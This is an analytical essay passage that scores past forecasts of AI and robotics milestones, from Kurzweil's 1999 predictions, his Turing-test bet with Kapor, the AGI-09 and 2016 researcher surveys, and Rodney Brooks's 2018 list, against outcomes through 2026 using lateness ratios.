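The first eight predictions in the table are for 2009, and their wording and verdicts come from Kurzweil's 2010 review. The wording of the last two comes from *Some of Kurzweil's predictions in 1999 about 2019*, a forum post that quotes the book.

| Prediction | Due | Kurzweil's verdict | At the due date | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken-language interfaces are ubiquitous, and "quite responsive and precise" for routine matters | 2009 | partially correct | wrong | right |
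| Buying from an animated personality "is like talking to a person using videoconferencing" | 2009 | partially correct | wrong | wrong as a routine way to shop |
| Intelligent assistants are "a primary interface" for information services | 2009 | partially correct | wrong | right, mostly without the animated face |
| "Most textual language is created by speaking" | 2009 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| "Synthetic voices sound fully human" | 2009 | partially correct | wrong | right for single sentences |
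| Translating telephones are "commonly used for many language pairs" | 2009 | essentially correct | wrong | available on many phones, but use is unclear |
| "Household robots have emerged, but are not yet fully accepted" | 2009 | correct | right | still right |
| Virtual sexual partners are popular but "more game-like than real" | 2009 | correct | partly right | out of date, since they now converse fluently |
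| People are starting "relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers, and lovers" | 2019 | – | right for companions | right, except perhaps for caretakers |
| Most interaction with computers is by gesture and "two-way natural-language spoken communication" | 2019 | – | wrong | wrong |

Even Kurzweil himself rated only three of these eight predictions about talking machines correct or nearly so, compared with 86 per cent of his whole list. His easier successes were about equipment, such as portable computers, wireless connections and downloaded music.

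Several of the predictions that failed for 2009 came true much later. If assistants became a primary interface in 2023, when ChatGPT reached 100 million weekly users, the ratio is 2.4. Synthetic voices matched recordings of people for single sentences in 2017, a ratio of 1.8. In 2024 Samsung began selling phones that translate calls as people speak, so the ratio for the translating telephone is 2.5 if being on sale is enough. People still don't dictate most text, so the ratio for that forecast is above 2.7. Some of Kurzweil's readers have suggested that he is usually right but ten years early, and others that he expects everything to happen twice as fast as it does. These figures can't be used to tell which suggestion is better, because both give 2019 for a forecast made in 1999 about 2009.

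Neither correction would fix every forecast on the list, though. The companionship forecast for 2019 was on time, with a ratio of 0.9 if Replika's launch in 2017 counts as the beginning. It predicted only that some people would start forming such relationships, a much weaker claim than those using "most" or "ubiquitous".

Kurzweil's robot forecast for 2009 was accurate because it was modest. By 2010 iRobot had sold more than 5 million home robots, mostly vacuum cleaners, but most households had none. In the same book, he made the more ambitious prediction that household robots would be ubiquitous and reliable by 2019, which was still not true in 2026.

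### Why the scores range from 7 to 94 per cent

Kurzweil has scored his 2009 predictions twice. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* reports an early count of 108 predictions, of which he called 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. In October 2010 he divided the list into 147 predictions and called 115 correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He used "essentially correct" for predictions he expected to come true within a year or two, which he thought fair because the book gave dates by decade.

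For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who later co-wrote the case studies of AI predictions, divided the same material into 172 predictions. He asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A separate group recruited through a volunteering website gave harsher ratings. Armstrong had earlier rated ten randomly chosen predictions himself, and his ratings were the most favourable of the three sets, with five predictions at least partly true. He concluded that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment".

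Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with the predictions for 2019. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* reports 3,078 ratings from 34 volunteers, who were each sent 105 statements in random order. Armstrong told them to judge the world as it was in 2019. By spring 2020, the pandemic had briefly made two false predictions true, that most meetings and most teaching would take place remotely, for reasons unrelated to Kurzweil's argument.

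| Scorer | List | True or nearly | False or nearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early count | 108 for 2009 | 94% | not known |
| Kurzweil, 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% | 46% |
| Website volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 105 for 2019 | 24% | 65% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | 7% | not comparable |

Luu's figure isn't quite comparable with the others, because he scored a list from Wikipedia that Diamandis had cited. The New Atlantis reports that the journalist Alex Knapp also reviewed the 2009 list for Forbes and found most of it wrong.

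Much of the disagreement comes from Kurzweil's generous reading of his own predictions, as with the translating telephone. He concedes that nobody could buy one in June 2009. His main evidence is Jibbigo, a phone app that translated between Spanish and English when it appeared that October and added three more languages the following year. He argues that "commonly used" doesn't mean ubiquitous, but a new app with one language pair is hardly in common use "for many language pairs". He also counts the technology twice. The book mentions translation again in a passage on devices for deaf people, and he cites the same app there and marks the prediction "correct" without qualification.

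The Long Now Foundation's *Is Kurzweil's future arriving* describes Kurzweil's similar defence of his forecast about eyeglasses that project images into the eye. He pointed out that some such displays existed and that he had not said they would be common. This is a fair reading of his wording, but a forecast that only a few examples will exist is a very weak one.

Scorers also differ in how they divide the text into predictions. Kurzweil predicted that cars would drive themselves on "intelligent roads", mainly on long journeys, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. He counted this as one prediction and marked it wrong. Armstrong's list split it into two, and a volunteer rated the first false and the second true. The split raised the score from zero out of one to one out of two by counting a statement that almost anybody could have made in 1999. Splitting can also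 lower a score when several statements depend on the same mistaken assumption.

Easy predictions distort all these totals. In the 2019 exercise, the prediction that volunteers rated most accurate was that the existence of an underclass would continue to be an issue. They unanimously rated five predictions false, all of them about virtual reality or artificial touch. Armstrong's volunteers are probably the best guide to the whole list, because there were many of them and they had no stake in the result. But an overall percentage is little help in judging how well Kurzweil foresaw talking machines.

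### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's 2002 bet with Mitchell Kapor left less room for interpretation. Kapor predicted that "by 2029 no computer" would have passed the Turing test, and Kurzweil bet that one would. Theirs was the first bet on Long Bets, the Long Now Foundation's register of long-term predictions. The $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, if Kapor wins, and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins.

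Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, sets out the rules. A committee of three runs the test: Kurzweil, Kapor and a neutral member, or people who stand in for them. The committee picks three judges and three human contestants whom the judges do not know. Each judge exchanges typed messages with the computer and with each of the three people for two hours apiece, so one trial takes 24 hours of interviews. Contestants may invent their life stories. The computer has to meet two conditions:

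- At least two of the three judges must say that it is human.
- Each judge also ranks the four contestants from 1, the least human, to 4, the most human. The computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the people.

The computer passes the ranking test if two of the three judges place it among the two most human contestants. Its median rank is then at least 3, so it could fail only if two people both had a median of 4. That would take four top rankings, and the three judges give only three. But with so few judges, the result depends partly on luck. A machine exactly as convincing as the people would reach a median of at least 3 only half the time. This may be why the rules require at least three trials in a session, though they don't specify how many the computer must pass.

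#### Kapor's argument from the body

Kapor argued that a computer has no body, senses or feelings, and so cannot have the human experiences that people constantly draw on when they talk. He thought people cannot fully put into words most of what they learn from these experiences, so a computer that learned by reading would never find it. He could imagine a machine getting a perfect score on an American college entrance exam, but he thought "a smart judge bent on exposing it" would succeed by asking about the most human parts of life.

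Kurzweil replied that hardware would match the brain before 2020 and that brain research would supply the software. He expected that once a machine had mastered basic language, it would educate itself by "rapidly reading all human literature" and millions of websites. He also thought that no trick or method simpler than human intelligence could pass a properly designed test.

The evidence so far favours Kurzweil's view that a machine could learn enough from text to pass as human. Jones and Bergen's interrogators did particularly badly when they asked about human experiences, the questions Kapor expected to expose a machine. This doesn't completely refute Kapor, because he had a determined expert in mind and those interrogators were amateurs who had only minutes.

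#### How the bet compares with tests already passed

| | Jones and Bergen's three-player games | The bet |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 5 or 15 minutes for two conversations at once | 2 hours for each contestant |
| People beside the machine | one | three |
| Judges | students and paid online participants | three people chosen by the committee |
| Standard | win about half of many games | fool two judges and match two people in the ranking |

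Two hours give a skilled judge time to return to an earlier story, test it for contradictions and try many odd requests. Current programs can keep a conversation that long in memory without difficulty, but they may struggle to maintain a consistent personality throughout. The Finnish games, some of them nearly as long, tested this only weakly because the judges asked few questions. Nobody has yet shown that a program can withstand two hours of expert questioning.

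*How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil expected a long period of dubious claims before a machine truly passed the test. He also expected arguments over easier tests. When the program Eugene Goostman made headlines in 2014, Kurzweil published his own disappointing conversation with it and did not claim to have won.

The bet was still open in December 2026, and no official session seems to have taken place. The rules allow one before 2029, but whoever requests it must find the funding. In 2025, forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave an 85 per cent chance that a machine would pass under these rules. Traders in a prediction market, *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, gave Kurzweil a 60 per cent chance of winning. The two groups may have disagreed about the technology,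 but even if a machine is capable of passing, Kurzweil wins only if the committee holds a test and accepts the result.

In a film Kurzweil made, a simulated woman called Ramona fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. Kurzweil says that Kapor would then deserve the money, but that his own view of the future would be "essentially correct" because his critics expected the machine centuries later or never. A pass in 2033 would be late, with a ratio of 31/27, or 1.15, but his forecast would still be much closer than most forecasts of talking machines. By the looser standard of Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, a machine passed in 2025, slightly earlier than Kurzweil predicted, which gives a ratio of 0.85.

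## Researchers' forecasts from 2009 to 2018

Kurzweil derived his dates from one theory about computing power. Between 2009 and 2018, other researchers predicted when machines would gain many of the same abilities. They didn't agree on a theory, and some gave probabilities for their dates. Two surveys and one personal list from these years are specific enough to score. These forecasts were mostly more accurate than those of the RAND panels, and they tended to place fluent writing later than it arrived.

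### The AGI-09 survey

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI) held in Washington in March 2009. AGI means machines with abilities as broad as a person's. Eleven respondents were academics, six of them PhD students, and the others included company researchers, heads of small laboratories and a patent attorney. All but four did AI research. The respondents estimated when a machine would pass the Turing test, do as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), produce science of Nobel Prize quality, and exceed human intelligence.

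AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* notes that people who attend such a conference are probably more optimistic than their colleagues. In 2006, participants at a conference marking the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth meeting voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 answers, 41 per cent were "more than 50 years" and 41 per cent were "never".

The table's median dates come from Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), except the one for superhuman intelligence, which comes from *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018).

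| Milestone | Median date | What happened | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-grade schoolwork | 2030 | 2019 or 2023 | 0.48 or 0.67 |
| Turing test | 2040 | 2025, for short games | 0.52 |
| Nobel-quality science | 2045 | 2026, if mathematics counts | 0.47 |
| Superhuman intelligence | 2045 | unfulfilled, not yet due | – |

In 2019 a program from the Allen Institute for AI correctly answered more than 90 per cent of the multiple-choice questions on an eighth-grade science exam, excluding those with diagrams. A stricter scorer could date the school milestone to 2023, when GPT-4 could handle school exams in most subjects. The science milestone is harder to date. The makers of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but people had chosen the problem and designed the program for it. By late 2026 AI programs were proving theorems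 that mathematicians had wanted to prove for decades. This work seems good enough to meet the milestone, although there is no Nobel Prize for mathematics.

In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, a blog post about the survey, Elhefnawy (2010) guessed that such a group would be too optimistic. On these readings, the group was instead too pessimistic, and three of the four milestones took roughly half to two thirds of the time it expected.

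Individual forecasts varied widely around the medians. For the Turing test, the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance of a pass by 2020 and a 90 per cent chance only by 2075, so a pass in 2025 was early but not very surprising. By Elhefnawy's count, 15 of the 21 respondents expected a pass by the 2040s. One respondent, in another blog post called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), reads the survey's chart as showing that 42 per cent, or nine people, expected it within ten to twenty years, which proved correct. Respondents were more divided on superhuman intelligence. Elhefnawy counts 11 who expected it by the 2040s and nine who answered "never", so the median of 2045 describes the group's views poorly.

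The Turing test these people had in mind was also harder than the one programs have passed. When respondents asked which version to consider, the organisers told them to think of an hour's conversation, because a chatbot might get through five minutes with tricks. The respondent who wrote the blog post had always assumed the judges would understand psychology and AI. Some of the Finnish games of 2026 lasted an hour, but the judges were not experts and asked few questions. If the test requires an hour with expert judges, the forecast is still unresolved, and its deadline is 2040.

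### Which milestone would come first?

The respondents agreed that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other milestones, but they disagreed about the order of the rest. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine clever enough to pass the test would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another said the machine would also have to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third respondent thought a program might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing "without actually creating an AI as intelligent as a third-grade child".

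The remark about exams was a good forecast, because the program that passed the science exam in 2019 could not do most of what a child does. The argument about hiding was also partly right. In Jones and Bergen's games, GPT-4.5 passed for a person far more often when it was given a persona. But researchers found a suitable disguise much sooner than this argument implied, and machines passed for people before they did outstanding science, which matches the order of the median forecasts.

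The respondents were less perceptive about the effect of money. The organisers asked how the dates would change if governments or companies spent $100 billion a year on AGI, though a typing error changed this to $1 billion on some forms. Most dates moved by only a few years. Several people thought that much money would slow the field down by turning researchers into administrators, and many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people. The latter view has some support, since eight researchers at Google wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern language models. But turning that design into a program that could pass for a person took enormous amounts of computing, which only rich organisations could afford.

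### Whether the machine would need a body

The organisers also asked whether the first human-level machine would have a physical body, a virtual body in a simulated world, or only a minimal one for communicating by text or voice. Goertzel and colleagues write that a few respondents were "highly bullish on robotics" as a fairly quick route to AGI, while the rest felt that it was "probably not necessary". Their article does not give how many chose each kind of body. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), an academic paper on the survey, reports that a majority favoured combining several methods over relying on one.

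This group therefore does not seem to have had a simple bias towards bodies. They had heard Brooks's and Harnad's arguments for twenty years, but most still thought a machine could do without robotics. However, someone could think robotics unnecessary and still believe that a machine should learn in a virtual body.

A later survey suggests that many researchers made this distinction. In 2012 and 2013 Müller and Bostrom asked four groups of specialists which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, and received 170 responses. Respondents could tick any number of items on a list. Only 4.1 per cent ticked "robotics", but 34.9 per cent ticked "embodied systems". Only slightly more ticked each of the three items that led to language models: neural networks (39.6 per cent), faster hardware (37.3 per cent) and large datasets (35.5 per cent). The most popular choice, at 47.9 per cent,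 was cognitive science, the study of how minds work, which contributed much less directly to language models.

Müller and Bostrom had wondered whether people who considered embodied systems crucial would expect a longer wait, but they found no such relationship. A quarter of the responses came from people who had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI where Dreyfus was a main speaker. This group's choices did not differ significantly from those of the others, except on copying the brain in software.

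### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed a larger and less self-selected group for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). In May and June 2016 they wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied (21 per cent). They left the subject out of the invitation so as not to attract only people with strong views.

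Some respondents gave the years by which an event had a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 25 and 50 years. For human-level AI, the people who named years tended to forecast earlier dates, even though the two questions were equivalent. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reached 50 per cent.

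Wording had a still larger effect when the question was about machines replacing people in general. Respondents gave an even chance that within 45 years unaided machines would "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". When they were asked when machines could take over every occupation, they gave 122 years. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so at least one of these answers is a poor guide to what the respondents believed. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* reports that some of the same people answered again in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, and that their date for high-level machine intelligence had moved from 2062 to 2076.

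The survey's 32 narrow tasks are more useful because Grace and colleagues described each in at least a sentence and asked only when it would be feasible. A laboratory demonstration is enough to show that a task is feasible. Between 24 and 52 people considered each task. The table shows six tasks that a humanlike agent might perform, with ratios counted from 2016.

| Task | Median wait | Due | What happened | Lateness ratio |
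|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing-shop employee | 5.6 years | 2022 | apparently unfulfilled | above 1.8 |
| Transcribe varied accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 7.8 years | 2024 | about 2023 | 0.9 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a human operator, without annoying customers more | 8.2 years | 2024 | not yet, on evidence from 2026 | above 1.2 |
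| Read a passage aloud so that an expert cannot tell it from a voice actor | 9 years | 2025 | close by 2025, but with ordinary listeners | unresolved |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 9.6 years | 2026 | 2023 | 0.73 |
| Beat the fastest human runners over 5 km of city streets, on two legs | 11.8 years | 2028 | 2026 | 0.85 |

#### Essays, transcription and speech

The essay forecast came true early. In 2023 Steffen Herbold and colleagues had teachers grade argumentative essays by secondary-school students and by ChatGPT, and the teachers gave ChatGPT's essays higher marks. Those essays were not about history, but history should not be much harder. The survey also required the essay to get past plagiarism detectors, which look for copied passages, but a language model mostly writes new sentences.

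In 2024, Chloe Patman and Eleanor Chodroff reported that the large version of OpenAI's Whisper transcribed speech better than British listeners in every condition they tested except pub noise. They did not test a wide range of accents, so the ratio of 0.9 is slightly generous.

Reading aloud is the least certain of the six. In 2025, Nadine Lavan and colleagues found that listeners judged computer copies of particular people's voices to be human 58 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for real recordings. But the forecast was about an expert listening to a whole passage, and these listeners weren't experts and heard only short clips.

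Telephone banking combines several things that voice programs still did badly, though it looks easier than writing history essays and the researchers expected it sooner. Even with clear sound, the voice agents in *τ-Voice* completed far fewer customer-service tasks than GPT-5 did in text. Those tasks came from shops, airlines and phone companies, but a bank's are unlikely to be easier. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because a voice bot had reduced the number of calls. It reversed the decision within weeks, after the staff union said calls were increasing. A forecast about banking by typed chat would have been much more accurate.

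#### Laundry and running

Laundry-folding robots have improved a great deal since 2010, when PR2 folded towels slowly. In 2022 a Berkeley team's robot folded crumpled garments in under two minutes on average, with a 93 per cent success rate. In 2025 the company Dyna Robotics said that its robot had folded napkins for 24 hours, almost without mistakes, at about 60 per cent of a person's speed. But napkins are easy to fold, and a shop employee can fold a shirt in well under a minute. Of the six tasks, the researchers expected this one soonest, and it has the worst score.

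The researchers expected the 5 km race to take the longest, but robots reached that level early. The Honor robot that won the Beijing half-marathon in April 2026 averaged 2 minutes 23 seconds per kilometre. At that pace it would run 5 km in just under 12 minutes, and the men's world record on the road is 12 minutes 49 seconds. Nobody seems to have staged the exact race in the forecast, but a robot that can keep up this pace for four times the distance could surely win it.

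The survey therefore gives mixed evidence about how well researchers predicted physical abilities. They expected robots to fold clothes about four years before programs could write good school essays, but the essays came first. They correctly expected machines to write those essays before one could outrun an athlete. Among their largest errors, which involved neither conversation nor movement, was the forecast that machines would need about 43 years to prove publishable theorems routinely and without help. Machines were doing so after ten years, a ratio of 0.23.

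### Rodney Brooks's list of 1 January 2018

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published predictions, with dates attached, about robotics and AI, self-driving cars and space travel. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) explains that he wanted to cool what he saw as "irrational exuberance" about all three fields.

His dates come in three forms. "NET 2028" means "no earlier than 2028", so the prediction is right if the event has not happened before then. "BY 2040" means the event will happen by 2040. "NIML", for "not in my lifetime", means not before 2050, when he would be 95.

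A "no earlier than" (NET) date has no lateness ratio, because it holds even if the machine never appears. Anyone can make correct NET predictions by choosing things that are very hard to build. Brooks recognized this weakness, and in 2021 he used pale blue to mark NET predictions that had come true but whose subject still did not exist years later. NET predictions are useful mainly when other people expected the machine sooner, as they often did in 2018.

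| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Brooks's verdict by mid-2026 | An independent reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that gets around almost any US home: laboratory demonstration | NET 2026 | none yet | right if the robot must climb steps |
| The same robot on sale | NET 2030 (expensive), NET 2035 (affordable) | "in real danger" | not yet due |
| Robot that gives the elderly physical help with several tasks | NET 2028 | correct, called early | almost certainly right |
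| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, BY 2040 | very slow progress | not yet due |
| Talking agent with long-term context and without repetitive patterns: laboratory demonstration | NET 2023 | half achieved in 2023 | perhaps too late, since a partial version existed in 2021 |
| The same agent in use | 2025 | too optimistic | about right for memory, debatable for repetition |

#### Robots for the home and for the elderly

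The home robot has to cope with steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) found no demonstration of a robot that could cross a cluttered home and manage even one step. Wheeled robots such as Amazon's Astro navigate well but can't climb steps. Physical Intelligence's tidying robots also ran on wheels, so they don't contradict his finding.

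Four-legged robots are a better objection, since several models can climb stairs. In 2023 Matthew Chang and colleagues tested a navigation program on a four-legged robot and a wheeled one, and the robots reached the requested object 83 per cent of the time across nine unfamiliar homes. Brooks excludes small four-legged robots because he considers them unsafe near children and useless for anything besides scrambling about. But his 2018 forecast required only that the robot get around, so he is adding conditions. His forecast is still right, because a robot that fails about one time in six falls short of handling "just about any US home".

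*House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, from the summer of 2026, is the most recent review. In it, Brooks writes that his dates for selling such a robot are in danger because nobody has demonstrated one. Under his definition, a delay cannot make a NET ("no earlier than") date wrong, so he evidently also treats these dates as rough guesses about when the robots will arrive.

In the same post he marks the elder-care prediction correct 18 months early. The robot would have to help with several tasks, such as getting out of bed, washing and using the toilet. He says nobody has a solid demonstration of even one, though in January he had acknowledged that a few laboratories had demonstrated single tasks. Japan's research institute Riken showed a robot lifting a person from a bed in 2009, and in 2025 a humanoid from Waseda University rolled a man onto his side, as a nurse does to change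 a nappy. The humanoid's developer hoped to have it ready for use around 2030. His early call is safe because none of these machines comes close to being a general helper on sale before 2028.

Brooks co-founded a company that sells wheeled warehouse robots, so his verdicts on humanoids need some checking. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of the AI industry, also predicted in *six or seven predictions for ai 2026* that domestic humanoids would be "all demo and very little product" that year. This is only weak confirmation, because he cites Brooks on the difficulty. Hardly any of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to households, which is better evidence.

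#### Dexterous hands

In 2018 Brooks wrote that robot hands in wide use had not improved for forty years. By 2026 he saw real progress only in suction grippers, which are good at picking packages from a jumbled pile. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected robots to match a shop employee at folding clothes by 2022, while Brooks thought that dexterous hands would not be generally available before 2030. These forecasts don't contradict each other, because a laboratory robot can come long before a product, but Brooks's was the better guide.

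He has since become more pessimistic. In 2025 he predicted that the dexterity of robots in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In 2018 he had given 2040 as his deadline for good robot hands, adding "I hope!". Both forecasts can be right only if such hands arrive between 2036 and 2040.

Brooks calls the dancing and somersaults of humanoid robots "theater", because engineers train each routine for a particular hard floor. This kind of training suits a road race far better than housework, which may explain why the 2016 respondents were too pessimistic about running and too optimistic about laundry.

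#### The talking agent with a memory

In 2018 Brooks predicted that a conversational agent that "carries long term context" and doesn't easily fall into recognisable, repeated patterns would be in use in 2025. He chose that date because people already had smart speakers that could run it. At the start of 2024 he judged that ChatGPT met half of the prediction, since it talked without obvious patterns but remembered nothing beyond the current conversation. In January 2026 he wrote, "I was too optimistic." He thought language models would need some added form of memory for past events, and that this needed a good deal more work.

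OpenAI had already begun testing a memory for ChatGPT in February 2024, and in April 2025 it let the program draw on a user's earlier conversations in general. ChatGPT therefore had long-term context in 2025, which gives a ratio of 1. Brooks marks himself down because no agent yet talks as if it understands "the flow of human worlds, emotions, and expectations", but this is a much higher standard than he set in 2018. Later clarifications shouldn't change a forecast's score in either direction.

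The half that Brooks thought had been achieved is more doubtful. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues estimated, based on a sudden rise in words such as "delves", that at least 13.5 per cent of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with a language model. A program that overuses certain words so recognisably arguably does fall into patterns, though Brooks was probably thinking of older chatbots that repeated whole phrases. His earliest date for a laboratory version, 2023, may have been slightly late, because Facebook released BlenderBot 2.0, a research chatbot that stored facts from earlier conversations, in July 2021. However, it was much less fluent than ChatGPT.

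Brooks graded himself more generously on language models in general. He had predicted that the "next big thing" in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he marked this correct when language models took off in 2023. But language models are deep learning, so the prediction as worded was still unresolved in 2026. He admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models and that he was lucky with the year.

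He had dismissed them in the 2021 scorecard, where he compared GPT-3 to a ouija board and wrote that its random rants "will not let it be part of any serious product". In March 2021, OpenAI said that more than 300 applications were using GPT-3, and in 2022 it released ChatGPT, which runs on GPT-3's successors. His criticism that GPT-3 often wrote nonsense was fair, but he mistakenly treated this as a permanent limit.

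In 2018, Brooks got the order broadly right by predicting that talking agents would come before capable robots. He expected a talking agent in 2025, physical help for the elderly no earlier than 2028, an affordable home robot no earlier than 2035, and a robot as attentive and faithful as a dog no earlier than 2048. In 1990 he had expected the opposite order.

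## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In 1990, Brooks expected capable robots to come before fluent conversation, but by 2018 he expected them to come after it. In a related change across 24 forecasts made between 1950 and 2018, early forecasters put machines' mastery of language much too early, and some later ones put it too late.

The table groups the forecasts by whether they concern language, physical skill or a machine with most of a person's abilities. No source contributes more than two forecasts to a group, so long lists such as Kurzweil's don't dominate. The table leaves out films, the disputed *Life* quotation, and forecasts that give only an earliest date. It also leaves out forecasts whose deadlines have not passed, unless the event has already happened.

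| Group | Source | Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Turing | 1950 | Passes for a person in typed chat | 2000 | 2025 | 1.5 |
| Language | RAND panel | 1964 | Translates with correct grammar | 1978 | 2016 | 3.7 |
| Language | RAND panel | 1964 | Scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 | 2023 | 2.3 |
| Language | Firschein's specialists | 1973 | Types speech as accurately as a typist | 1986 | 2016 | 3.3 |
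| Language | Firschein's specialists | 1973 | Takes spoken orders | 1980 | 2015 | 6.0 |
| Language | Kurzweil | 1999 | Assistants are a primary interface | 2009 | 2023 | 2.4 |
| Language | Kurzweil | 1999 | Telephones translate calls | 2009 | 2024 | 2.5 |
| Language | AGI-09 survey | 2009 | Passes the Turing test | 2040 | 2025 | 0.52 |
| Language | Machine-learning survey | 2016 | Writes a good school essay | 2026 | 2023 | 0.73 |
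| Language | Machine-learning survey | 2016 | Handles telephone banking | 2024 | not yet | above 1.2 |
| Language | Gartner | 2016 | People talk more to bots than to a spouse | 2020 | not yet | above 2.2 |
| Language | Brooks | 2018 | Talking agent with a memory | 2025 | 2025 | 1.0 |
| Body | RAND panel | 1964 | Robot services, including housework | 1988 | not yet | above 2.5 |
| Body | Firschein's specialists | 1973 | Factory robot with vision | 1980 | about 1980 | 1.0 |
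| Body | Moravec | 1991 | Almost any simple chore | 2010 | not yet | above 1.8 |
| Body | Kurzweil | 1999 | Household robots are everywhere | 2019 | not yet | above 1.35 |
| Body | South Korean ministry | 2006 | A robot in every household | 2020 | not yet | above 1.4 |
| Body | Machine-learning survey | 2016 | Folds laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | not yet | above 1.8 |
| Body | Machine-learning survey | 2016 | Outruns the best athletes over 5 km | 2028 | 2026 | 0.85 |
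| Whole person | Simon | 1960 | Any work a person can do | 1980 | not yet | above 3.3 |
| Whole person | Good | 1962 | Educated machine that designs better ones | 1978 | not yet | above 4.0 |
| Whole person | Good | 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | 2000 | not yet | above 1.7 |
| Whole person | Minsky | 1967 | Few compartments of intellect left | 1997 | not yet | above 1.9 |
| Whole person | 1972 poll | 1972 | Adult human intelligence | 2022 | not yet | above 1.08 |

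Some events have not happened, so the median for each group is only a lower bound.

| Group | Forecasts | Fulfilled by December 2026 | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 12 | 10 | at least 2.2 |
| Body | 7 | 2 | at least 1.4 |
| Whole person | 5 | 0 | at least 1.9 |

A far larger share of the language forecasts than of the body forecasts has been fulfilled. This share is a better comparison than the median ratios, which misleadingly make the body forecasts look more accurate. Most of the language ratios are final, while five of the seven body ratios are still growing. If robots that could do general housework arrived in 2040, for example, the body median would be at least 2.

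The medians also depend on which forecasts the table includes. Adding HAL's conversation and Apple's Knowledge Navigator, each with a ratio of 1.6, would lower the language median to about 1.9. With so few forecasts, small differences between groups mean little.

Counting from widespread use instead of the first working machine barely changes the median for the language forecasts, because several of them already required people to use the technology, and general chatbots spread within a year of ChatGPT's release. By the same standard, none of the seven body forecasts would count as fulfilled. For example, a robot that runs 5 km has no everyday use, and cameras on factory robots never reached tens of millions of users, though that is a harsh standard for factory equipment.

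### Were the forecasts too early?

In 18 of the 24 cases, the event came later than predicted or is already overdue by more than the tolerance of a tenth. Three forecasts were right, if we count the 1972 poll, which is still within the tolerance, and three events came early. The overall median ratio of actual to predicted wait is at least 1.8, so a typical forecaster who predicted a machine in ten years should have predicted at least eighteen.

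The bias towards optimism is much clearer in the older forecasts. Of the 16 made before 2006, 14 were too optimistic and none was too pessimistic. Of the eight made since then, four were too optimistic and three too pessimistic. But the Turing test and the 5 km race were forecast for after 2026 and are in the table only because they happened early. Without them, recent forecasts still lean towards optimism.

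AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* found a similar pattern in public forecasts of human-level AI. All six forecasts made before 1980 gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years. The probability of that happening by chance is 1.6 per cent (0.5⁶). From 1980 onwards, predicted waits showed no clear trend.

### Two opposite mistakes about language

Forecasters' dates only partly support the common diagnosis that they gave too much weight to bodies and too little to language. The RAND automation panel, Kurzweil in 1999 and Brooks in 2018 all expected useful language programs before general household robots. Moravec expected the opposite, with robots doing simple chores by 2010 and reasoning like people by 2040. The machine-learning researchers of 2016 expected laundry-folding four years before good school essays, but running after both. Firschein's specialists expected factory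 robots at about the same time as spoken ordering and well before accurate dictation.

Forecasters overestimated robots, and until the 1970s they overestimated language programs just as badly. The five language forecasts made by 1973 have a median ratio of 3.3, while the five made since 2009 have a median of 1.0. The second median will not change, because the two events that have not happened yet are already later than the middle case.

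Early forecasters mistakenly thought language would be easy. *AI prediction case study 1* suggests that the organisers of the Dartmouth meeting made this mistake because they understood certain concepts informally, could put part of that understanding into a formal model, and assumed they could formalise the rest. Ordinary words such as "culture" then made it hard to see how much the model left out. The same reasoning may explain the predicted dates for translators and talking typewriters. Programs with small vocabularies already worked, and it was natural to think that larger vocabularies would need only more of the same kind of work.

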